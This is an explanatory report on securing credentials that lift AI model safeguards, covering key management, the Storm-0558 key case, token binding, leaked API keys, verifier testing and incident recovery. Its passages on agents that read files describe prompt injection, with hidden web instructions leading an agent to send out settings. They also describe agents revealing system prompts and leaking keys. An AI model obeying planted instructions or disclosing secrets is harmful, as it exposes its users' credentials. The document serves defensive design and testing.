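The five shares are 65, 7, 62, 36 and 26. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236 and taking the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing by pooling their shares, because every possible secret from 0 to 96 fits their two numbers equally well. A real scheme works the same way, with a much larger number in place of 97.

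If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance that at least three lose theirs is about 0.12%. The same calculation applies if each has a 5% chance of selling. If the vendor had given all five a full copy of the key, the chance that at least one would sell it would be 23%. These figures assume that the losses and sales are independent, which they aren't if all five holders keep their shares in the same office safe. The holders should also combine their shares inside a new HSM, because if they use an ordinary computer, anyone who controls it gets the whole key.

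### Two-person approval

A vendor can set an HSM to sign only after two employees have each presented a smart card. This works well for a root key that the vendor uses a few times a year to approve other keys, but badly for everyday licences. If licences last one day, the vendor signs about 4,000 a day. Two employees who spent ten seconds on each licence would need eleven hours, so they would soon approve everything without reading it.

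The vendor can instead require two people to approve each important decision, such as adding a customer, widening a scope or changing the signing software. The server can then automatically renew licences within an approved scope. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend involving at least two people whenever staff handle keys by hand, especially if the keys are valuable or long-lived.

### What an HSM doesn't prevent

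An HSM keeps an intruder from copying the key, but not from using it. If he takes over the licensing server, he can have the HSM sign a licence that switches off every classifier at D-1203 until 2036. The HSM typically receives only a 32-byte hash, which doesn't reveal what the licence permits, and the request comes from an authorised server, so the HSM produces a valid signature. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore list exposure of the signing function as a threat alongside theft of the key.

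Capping the number of signatures per day helps only a little, because an intruder may need only one. If the vendor normally signs 4,000 licences a day and sets the cap at 5,000, the intruder can sign a thousand more without reaching the cap.

A better design uses a small, separate signing service that doesn't accept finished licences. The licensing server sends it only a deployment number. The service looks up the approved scope in a database that the licensing server can't change, writes the licence itself and passes the hash to the HSM to be signed. Some HSMs can run small programs, so the vendor could also have the HSM read the whole licence and refuse to sign any that lasts more than thirty days. An intruder would then have to corrupt the approvals, which need two people.

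The HSM is still worth having because an intruder who could only use it can no longer sign once the vendor removes his access. The vendor can also cancel the licences he obtained if it has a reliable record of every signature. An intruder who had copied the key could go on signing until every verifier stopped accepting it.

### Separate keys and planned replacement

Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise limiting each signing key to the smallest reasonable area, such as a single customer. A vendor with four models and three scopes might use twelve keys, one for each combination. Someone who stole the key for the cyber classifier on version 4.2 couldn't sign a licence for the biology classifier or for version 5. This works only if the verifier checks that each licence was signed with the key assigned to that model and scope. If it accepts a signature from any of the twelve keys, a thief with one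 key can sign licences for every model and scope.

Regular replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. The draft recommends these maximum periods:

| Where the signing key works | Longest use |
|---|---|
| A cloud service where several customers share the key | 30 days |
| A cloud service where each customer has a separate key | 3 months |
| An organisation's own premises | 1 year |

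System builders should take the current periods from the final version, which appeared on 15 September 2026, according to NIST's *News & Updates*.

To avoid interruptions when it replaces its signing key, the issuer publishes the new public key before it starts signing with the new private key. Verifiers must accept both keys until the last credential signed with the old one has expired. If the issuer replaces its key every 30 days and its credentials last 30 days, a thief who steals a key on its first day can use it for 60 days. If the credentials last one hour, the thief can use it for 30 days and an hour. After that, verifiers must reject every credential signed with the old key, whatever date it shows, because a thief can backdate a forgery.

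The issuer should then destroy every copy of the old private key, including the backups. Galluzzo told Fierce Network that companies should also make sure nobody has left a copy of a signing key in unsecured storage (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*). A verifier that receives a credential signed with a retired key should raise an alarm, because the cause is either a misconfigured server or an attack.

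### Storm-0558 and the Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group forged Microsoft login tokens to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department and read the mail of the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes what went wrong.

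The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Servers accepted a token signed with this key as proof that Microsoft had checked the user's login. The group could therefore name any user in a token, sign it and open that user's mailbox without a password.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The responsible staff received no alert about the key's age, so the key, which dated from 2016, still worked in 2023.

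The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, because Microsoft ran a separate login system with separate keys for businesses and governments. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single address where their software could fetch the current public keys for both systems. But it didn't adequately update the code libraries that check tokens, so they didn't distinguish the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, accepted a token for a government user that was signed with the consumer key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the stolen key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

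An AI provider could make the same mistake by publishing the keys for its ordinary and unlocked services in one list. Someone who stole an ordinary key could then use it to sign an unlock token. The provider can test for this by signing an unlock token with an ordinary key and checking that the verifier rejects it.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared which programs were opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. The alert had given false alarms before, but when it went off on 16 June, the staff investigated and called Microsoft. The alert relied on a more detailed log that the department had only because it paid for a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that log, and Microsoft couldn't provide the missing records later because it had never collected them.

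Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it realised that its own 2016 key had signed the tokens. (This seems inconsistent with the board's report that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June.) Besides disabling the key, Microsoft had to clear stored login data that other systems had already accepted. The disabled key then helped investigators track the attacker, since nobody else would still be trying to sign with it.

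Nobody has publicly explained how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to investigate a failure. Microsoft soon found that it had no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct its statement until March 2024. It investigated 46 theories, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. Storm-0558 had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key. It is also unclear whether the group took other keys. Google has linked at least one entity connected with the group to the RSA SecurID theft.

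If a crash dump was the cause, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft by keeping the key out of the crashing server's memory, but it wouldn't have made Exchange reject a consumer key. The board's finding that the intrusion "should never have occurred" seems fair, since replacing the key on schedule would have made the stolen one useless and checking its purpose would have protected the government accounts. The theft is also unexplained, and a company that doesn't know how a key got out can't be sure that the next one is safe.

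### Tokens that expire within an hour

Most thieves will try to steal one customer's credential, which is usually much easier to reach than the issuer's key. A conventional API key is a long string that a program sends with every request, and it often works until somebody cancels it. Short-lived tokens reduce the value of a copy:

1. The bank's software logs in and receives an access token and a refresh token.
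2. It sends the access token with each request to the model.
3. When the access token expires, it sends the refresh token to the login server.
4. The login server checks that the bank still has its entitlement and issues a new access token.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment will have half an hour on average to use it. The refresh token lasts longer, so it is more useful to a thief. But the software sends it only to the login server and can keep it away from the programs that handle prompts.

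When the provider cancels an entitlement, a token already issued may still work for up to an hour. For dangerous scopes, it seems worth checking the account's record at every request to avoid this delay. The server can also keep a list of the tokens it has issued and reject any others, even if their signatures are valid.

Each token should also name the service it is for, called its audience. A token for the unlocked cyber model won't work on the provider's biology model, as long as both services check this name.

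### Making a copied token useless

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out an internet standard, RFC 9449, that ties a token to a private key on the user's machine. It works like this:

1. The user's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key, preferably in a chip that won't release it.
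2. When it asks for a token, it proves that it has the private key. The issuer puts a hash of the matching public key into the token.
3. With every request, the software signs a short note containing the address it is contacting, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The server checks that the key that signed the note matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the note is recent, fits this request and hasn't appeared before.

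A thief who finds only the token can't sign the note. If he has also copied a signed note, it works only for the same type of request to the same address, and the server can reject it as a repeat. But someone who controls the user's machine for a few minutes could use it to sign notes dated next week. To prevent this, the server can require each note to contain a challenge it recently issued, like the random challenge in a signed licence.

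Mutual TLS does much the same thing in the connection itself. In normal TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the website proves its identity. With mutual TLS the user's machine does too, using a certificate and a private key. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate into the token, and the server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate. This suits a bank's servers, which often have certificates already. It can fail when the bank's network equipment decrypts and re-encrypts outgoing traffic, because the provider is then connected to that equipment instead of the bank's server. RFC 9449 avoids this problem by putting the proof in the request.

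Both methods stop an attacker from using a stolen token elsewhere, unless the private key is in an ordinary file that he can copy along with the token. They don't stop him from using the token on the user's machine while he is running programs there, because he can make the chip sign for him, just as an intruder on the licensing server can with the HSM.

### Limits and logs

Guessing a signed token or a 128-bit code is impractical, so limits on wrong attempts matter mainly for logins and account recovery. Rejected tokens can still be informative. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an immediate alert when a token has a missing or incorrect audience, since genuine software should almost never send such a token.

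Limits on successful use are also worth setting. If the bank's twelve testers together send 3,000 requests on a busy day, a daily cap of 5,000 won't affect them, but it will stop a thief from running 100,000 requests through their account in a day.

To investigate misuse, the provider needs a record of each use of a credential, but not the credential itself. Each token can carry an identifier, such as T-55182, that grants no access without the signature. The provider logs this identifier, the time, the account, the model, the safeguards lifted, the user's public key and whether the server accepted the request. If a credential has no identifier, the provider can log a keyed hash of it, using a key reserved for this purpose. A plain hash is safe only if the credential is long.

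Secrets tend to get into logs by accident. For example, when a request fails, the error-handling code may save the whole request, including the API key. The first server to receive the request should therefore check the credential and remove it before passing the rest on.

Intruders delete logs, so the provider should send copies to a system that the model's servers can add to but not edit. It should also let customers see the records of their own unlocked use at no extra charge. A customer such as the bank may recognize misuse that the provider would miss, such as a session at four in the morning, when the bank's testers were asleep. In the Microsoft case, a customer with good logs noticed an attack that Microsoft had missed.

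### Leaked keys for AI services

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, and much of its data comes from scanning public code. Contributions to public code grew by about 43%, so extra activity explains only part of the increase. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that such vendor counts depend on what the detector looks for and how it treats duplicates, and that finding a key doesn't prove the key worked.

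*Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services exposed on websites. These weren't specifically AI services, but the mistake is the same. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and about half disappeared within two weeks once the researchers began telling the owners. A token that expired after an hour would have been harmless for almost all of that year.

Security professionals leak keys too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had worked with NIST on the draft about protecting tokens. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a CISA contractor had exposed keys to several government cloud accounts in a public code repository.

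### Secrets in prompts

People also leak secrets by pasting them into prompts to AI models. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes recorded sessions in which people used AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. In a typical leak, the user pasted a whole settings file, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and told the agent to continue from a failed run. The agent then used a key from the file in its next step.

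A key that a user types into a chat becomes part of the conversation history. It may also be in the logs of the AI provider and any company that relays the request, and in the records the provider keeps to detect misuse. Deleting the chat won't necessarily remove the key from all of these.

If the provider trains on conversations, the key may also enter the training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that three deployed models returned what appear to be real API keys. The researchers also found all of these keys in public code, but didn't test whether they still worked. A provider can't easily delete one string from a trained model, so the owner has to cancel the key.

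An unlock password that users type into the prompt would have all these problems. Every legitimate use would create more copies of it, and people who handle support requests or review flagged conversations might be able to read them.

### Agents that read files

An agent can also pick up a secret that nobody gave it. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a program won't start. The agent opens the program's settings, which contain an API key, and the key becomes part of the text the model is working on. The agent might later copy the settings into a public bug report. Or it might read a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the settings to a stranger, and follow them.

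*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, and found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format. The search matched patterns, so some may have been invented or expired keys. It also found 6,128 references to system prompts, which suggests that many agents were revealing their instructions. SudoLM needs its password in the system prompt, so that password could leak in the same way.

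Keeping the key where the agent can't read it is safer than telling the agent to keep it confidential, because a model can misjudge a situation or follow someone else's instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes a vault outside the model. The agent writes a request without a key. A separate program adds the key just before sending the request, and the agent sees only the reply.

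An agent that has read malicious instructions can still send the vault harmful requests, so the vault should allow only the services and actions the task requires. A store that holds many customers' keys is also an attractive target. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their keys.

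### Checking the credential outside the model

The same approach works for unlock credentials. The user's software sends the credential separately from the prompt, and ordinary server software checks the signature, the key's purpose, the audience, the expiry time and the proof that the user holds the private key. It then deletes the credential from the request, applies the approved scope and passes only the prompt to the model. If the scope requires a model with fewer trained refusals, the prompt goes to that model instead.

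Ordinary software can compare two strings exactly and give the same answer every time, whereas Khan's password-trained models sometimes accepted a password for the wrong role. A user can also argue with a model or trick it into repeating something it has read, but the model can't reveal a credential it never received.

Others working on agent security have reached similar conclusions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed submissions to NIST and found that the most common requests included narrowly scoped credentials and a "deterministic" layer of enforcement, meaning one that follows fixed rules. These requests are evidence of opinion, not of how well such systems work, but the reasons for preferring ordinary software are strong enough without them. The model may still need to know which tasks are allowed so that it doesn't refuse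 them, and the server can tell it without revealing the credential.

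## Testing a scheme and recovering from a compromise

A vendor has to test that its verifier rejects forged and expired credentials, as well as that it accepts valid ones. Normal use may not reveal a failure to reject them, because honest customers rarely present such credentials. Exchange Online handled genuine tokens correctly, but it also accepted government tokens signed with a consumer key, and Microsoft learned this from an attack.

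ETSI (2021) published a test procedure for consumer devices such as smart locks and televisions, and its password tests suit unlock credentials well. The manufacturer writes down every way to log in and how it generates the passwords. A laboratory judges the described method, checks that the device follows it, and gives each test a pass or a fail. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, a manufacturer that meets the relevant ETSI provisions counts as complying with the UK's password rule.

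An AI vendor can start the same way, by listing everything that can lift a safeguard, including support tools and debugging settings. Testers then look for anything missing from the list. Under ETSI's procedure, a device fails if it has even one undocumented password login. The same rule makes sense for AI safeguards, because nobody will monitor or revoke a method they have forgotten about.

### Several hundred identifier-code pairs

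Next, the testers ask the real issuing service for about 500 codes, mostly for consecutive identifiers such as D-0001 to D-0500. They should cancel the codes afterwards, because the list would be worth stealing. They look for four things:

- **Repeats.** Among 500 random 128-bit codes, the chance of a match is practically zero, so one match is a failure. Codes from separate runs of Debian's faulty generator would contain at least one match about 98% of the time.
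- **Sequences.** The testers sort the codes by identifier and by time of issue. Codes that count upwards, or share a beginning or ending, fail.
- **Predictable changes.** When the identifier changes by one digit, about 64 of the code's 128 bits should change. A single comparison can easily give 55 or 75, but the average over 499 neighbouring pairs should be within one bit of 64. If D-0417 and D-0418 differ in only five bits, the scheme fails.
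- **Simple recipes.** The testers hash each identifier with the common hash functions, alone and joined to other public values such as the customer's name, and compare the results with the codes. Any match is a failure.

For derived codes, testers should also change the scope and the period separately while keeping the deployment the same. If the code doesn't change, that input was left out of the derivation. The sample should include pairs of deployment and scope numbers that look identical when joined without a separator, such as deployment 12 with scope 3 and deployment 1 with scope 23, which both become 123.

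A signed licence can safely have a sequential serial number because its security comes from the signature, so testers should apply the first three checks to the verifier's random challenges instead. For verified accounts, they can apply all four checks to API keys and recovery codes.

Codes can pass these checks and still be unsafe. Suppose the vendor computes each code as the SHA‑256 hash of the identifier and the word "heron". The 500 codes contain no repeats or sequences, half the bits change each time, and no simple recipe matches unless the testers try "heron". Yet anyone who finds that word in the software can compute every code. Statistical checks can't detect this weakness because they examine only the output.

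A sample can also miss a rare fault. If two of the vendor's 2,000 codes are faulty, a random sample of 500 will miss both about 56% of the time.

The testers therefore also have to read the program that makes the codes and check that its unpredictability comes from a sound random generator or a secret key that never leaves the issuer. ETSI likewise requires the laboratory to assess the generation method, including whether it produces passwords obviously related to public information such as a MAC address or a network name.

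### An independent search of a deployed copy

The vendor then gives a complete deployed machine to a team that didn't build it, along with the manuals, set-up programs and repair tools that customers receive. The team tries to find a secret that works somewhere else. ETSI lets a manufacturer's own staff act as the laboratory, but people testing a scheme they designed tend to miss the weaknesses they missed when designing it, so an outside team seems worth paying for.

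It helps to test two machines, so that the team can extract every key, password and certificate from both and compare them. Matching public keys are expected, but an identical private key or HMAC key is a failure, like the one Volkswagen's control units had. The team should also try to unlock the second machine with whatever it finds on the first, since different secrets can still come from a formula that both machines contain.

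For a hosted model, the deployed copy is the software on the customer's side. The team searches it for keys, then logs in with an ordinary account and tries every model and scope that the account shouldn't reach.

If the team finds nothing, the vendor should consider how much time and what resources the team had. An owner with a year and better equipment could find a flaw that two people missed in two weeks.

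### Credentials the verifier should reject

The testers first present a valid credential, because a broken verifier that rejects everything would otherwise pass. They then change one thing at a time.

| What they present | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| A licence that expired a minute ago | The classifier stays off |
| A single-use licence, presented twice | It works again, perhaps only after a restart or a restored disk |
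| A licence whose end date they have edited | The verifier accepts it although the signature no longer matches |
| A cyber licence with a biology request | The biology classifier lets the request through |
| D-0417's licence on D-0418 | It works |
| A licence with no end date | The verifier treats it as permanent |
| An old code after its replacement | Both codes work |

For most of these rows, the testers need licences with a valid signature but the wrong contents, which only the issuer can make. If they edit a genuine licence, the signature check will reject it, and they will learn nothing about the checks on date, scope and deployment. The vendor can set up a test issuing key for this, but must make sure that no customer's verifier accepts it.

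A draft test from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, applies the same idea to network software. It examines how a component handles a signed statement that fails validation. The component should check that the statement is addressed to components of its type and that the identity in the statement matches the signing certificate.

The testers should also send a thousand wrong codes in a row, as ETSI's laboratories do when they try to guess their way into a device. The verifier fails the test if it answers the last guess as quickly as the first and nobody at the vendor gets an alert. The testers should then disconnect the verifier from the store of codes, feed it a damaged file and crash it. The verifier fails this test if any of these faults leaves a safeguard off.

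### Checking that the safeguards return

A verifier can record that a licence has expired while the classifier stays off. To catch this, the testers run the same 200 requests before the unlock, during it and after it expires. The model should block the requests in the first run, answer them in the second and block them again in the third.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the first and third runs may differ slightly. A drop from 196 blocked requests in the first run to 195 in the third is normal variation, but a drop to 150 means some restrictions are still off.

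To test whether restrictions have been restored, testers should use requests that the unlocked version answers, and check that the same layer blocks each one before the unlock and after the restoration. When OpenAI removed the screening around GPT‑5.6 Sol, the model itself still refused nearly all the hard requests, so a test using those requests would give almost the same results whether or not the screening had been restored.

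They should repeat the third run in a conversation and an agent task that both began before the credential expired. A server that checks the credential only at the start of a session may keep that session unlocked for hours. The second run can produce dangerous answers, so they should do the testing in a closed environment, with harmless stand-ins where possible.

The vendor should repeat the last two sets of tests before every release, because a new model or an updated library can break a check that used to work.

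### Finding out what leaked

NIST's key-management guidance, SP 800-57, calls an undetected compromise the worst kind and makes anyone who suspects a compromise responsible for reporting it. The vendor should therefore give customers and outside researchers an address for such reports and have someone read them, including at weekends.

When a report arrives, the response team must work out how much has leaked. The signs below apply if the verifiers send their logs to the vendor.

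| What leaked | Likely signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | A credential that the vendor issued appears at an unfamiliar address | That credential |
| One deployment's key | Several valid codes for one site that the vendor never issued | That site's key and codes |
| The master key or signing key | Valid credentials for several sites that the vendor never issued | The key, and every credential that depends on it |

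An intruder who used the key inside the HSM without copying it may also have produced credentials for several sites. If so, the HSM's own record should show the suspicious signatures. If it doesn't, someone probably has a copy of the key. An intruder in the issuing service can access the replacement key too, so the vendor has to remove the intruder before issuing anything new.

The evidence may not show clearly whether the master key was stolen, especially if offline machines keep their own logs. A hosted provider can replace its key the same day, so it should assume theft and replace it. A vendor that would have to visit 2,000 machines has more reason to investigate first, but it should set a deadline of a day or so and treat the key as stolen if it hasn't ruled out theft by then.

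NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends handling incidents in order of risk, not arrival. By that standard, one leaked code for a biology classifier should usually take priority over a dozen leaked codes for a cyber classifier.

### Revoking, replacing and reviewing

SP 800-57 requires the owner of a compromised key to revoke it and stop protecting anything new with it. The new key must be independent of the old one. If the vendor replaced its master key K with HMAC(K, "version 2"), a thief who has K and knows the method could do the same calculation. NIST bans this kind of key update in US federal systems. The vendor has to draw a new random key instead. If only D-0417's key has leaked, the vendor can safely derive its replacement from K with a new issue number, because the thief doesn't have K.

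Revoking a signing key also cancels the licences of honest customers. NIST allows some trust in an old signature if other evidence shows that it predates the key's theft. The vendor's signing log could provide this evidence, if the thief couldn't alter it. A connected verifier could then keep accepting the licences listed in the log for a few days while customers collect new ones. An offline verifier can't consult the log, so it has to reject every licence signed with the revoked key.

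Investigators sometimes want to leave a stolen credential active so that they can watch the thief. NIST's incident guide describes the conflict between observing an attacker and recovering quickly. While the credential still unlocks the model, the thief may get further dangerous answers every hour. A good middle course for a provider that hosts the model is to restore the public safeguards for that credential without announcing it, and keep recording what the thief asks.

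The team should then review every request made with the credential since the earliest time it could have leaked, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. The customer can help separate its own requests from the thief's. For each of the thief's requests, the reviewers check whether the public version would have refused it. The vendor can't take back the model's answers, but it can warn a product's maker if the model wrote a working attack on that product. If the review depends on logs from a machine the suspect owns, the suspect may have deleted the important ones.

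Finally, the vendor tells the people affected. SP 800-57 recommends that the notice identify the key without revealing it, and give the date and time of the revocation and, where appropriate, the reason. Customers need this information soon so they can decide what to check in their own records. About two weeks passed between the first unauthorised access to Mythos Preview and the public report of that access.

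All this goes faster with a written recovery plan. NIST's version names the people to notify and the people who do the work, lists every key and its location, and explains how to obtain new keys. The vendor should keep a copy on paper, since the login system that protects the electronic copy may be what the attacker has taken over. (Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, drafted a revision of SP 800-57 that adds quantum-resistant algorithms, so builders should check which version is current.)

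### How long a stolen credential works

The damage from a theft depends partly on how long the thief can use what he took:

exposure = the smaller of (remaining life of the credential) and (time to notice + time to revoke + time for the revocation to reach the verifier)

Suppose the vendor notices a theft after two days and takes another hour to revoke the credential. The table compares three things the thief might have copied just after the vendor issued them. In the second case, the thief can obtain new tokens until the vendor stops him. In the third, he uses the licence on an offline machine and does not tamper with the verifier.

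| | One-hour token alone | One-hour token and the means to renew it | Thirty-day offline licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Time to revoke | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Further use after that | None | Up to 1 hour | 671 hours |
| Total exposure | 1 hour | Up to 50 hours | 720 hours |

If the thief stole only the token, it expired 47 hours before anyone noticed the theft, so slow detection made no difference. If the thief can renew the token, they have access for 50 hours, 48 of them before anyone notices. Noticing within an hour would cut the total to about three hours, whereas shortening the token's life from an hour to five minutes would cut it by only 55 minutes.

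With the offline licence, noticing the compromise within an hour would not shorten the exposure, because the revocation can't reach the machine. The licence keeps working until it expires, so only a shorter licence reduces the exposure. A fifteen-day licence would halve it, to 360 hours.

So a vendor with connected customers should spend its money on detection, and one with offline customers should shorten the licences. Offline licences can only be shortened so far, because somebody has to deliver each one by hand. NIST warns that frequent manual changes of keys can increase the risk of exposing them, and the same probably applies to licences that staff carry on memory sticks.

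### Emergency access

Suppose intruders are inside the bank's network on a Sunday night. The bank's team wants to use its copy of the model to analyse the intruders' malware, but the licence has just expired and the vendor's issuing service is down. A permanent bypass code that every verifier accepts would solve the problem at once.

It would also bring back the weakness of the ZTE base stations, where one PIN worked on every unit. The code has to work without the issuing service, so every verifier must be able to recognise it on its own. Storing only a hash of a long random code would stop owners from extracting it, but anyone who had ever used the code could still leak it and unlock all 2,000 deployments. Even if nobody leaked it, an attacker could cause an outage and wait for someone to type it in.

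A reserve licence, which the vendor signs in advance for each customer that needs one and the customer keeps sealed, is safer. The licence for D-0417 might lift only the cyber classifier, work only during the current quarter and expire 24 hours after its first use. The verifier records that first use in a hardware counter so that the owner can't restart the 24 hours. A stolen licence would therefore work for at most a day, at one site.

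A customer whom the vendor cuts off for misuse may still have an unopened reserve licence. The vendor should therefore give these licences only to customers who need urgent access, such as teams that respond to attacks, and should probably never issue one that lifts a biology classifier. Everyone else can use the model with its public safeguards until the service returns.

The vendor can also make outages rarer by running a second issuing service at another site, with its own HSM and the same approval rules. The second service needs an up-to-date list of revoked customers, or it will issue them new credentials.

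NIST advises organisations to write procedures for urgent tasks such as redeploying their main login system. The vendor should rehearse its own procedures by switching off the issuing service for an afternoon. The rehearsal fails if a verifier lifts a safeguard because it receives no response from the service, or if an engineer bypasses the outage with a code that isn't on the vendor's list.
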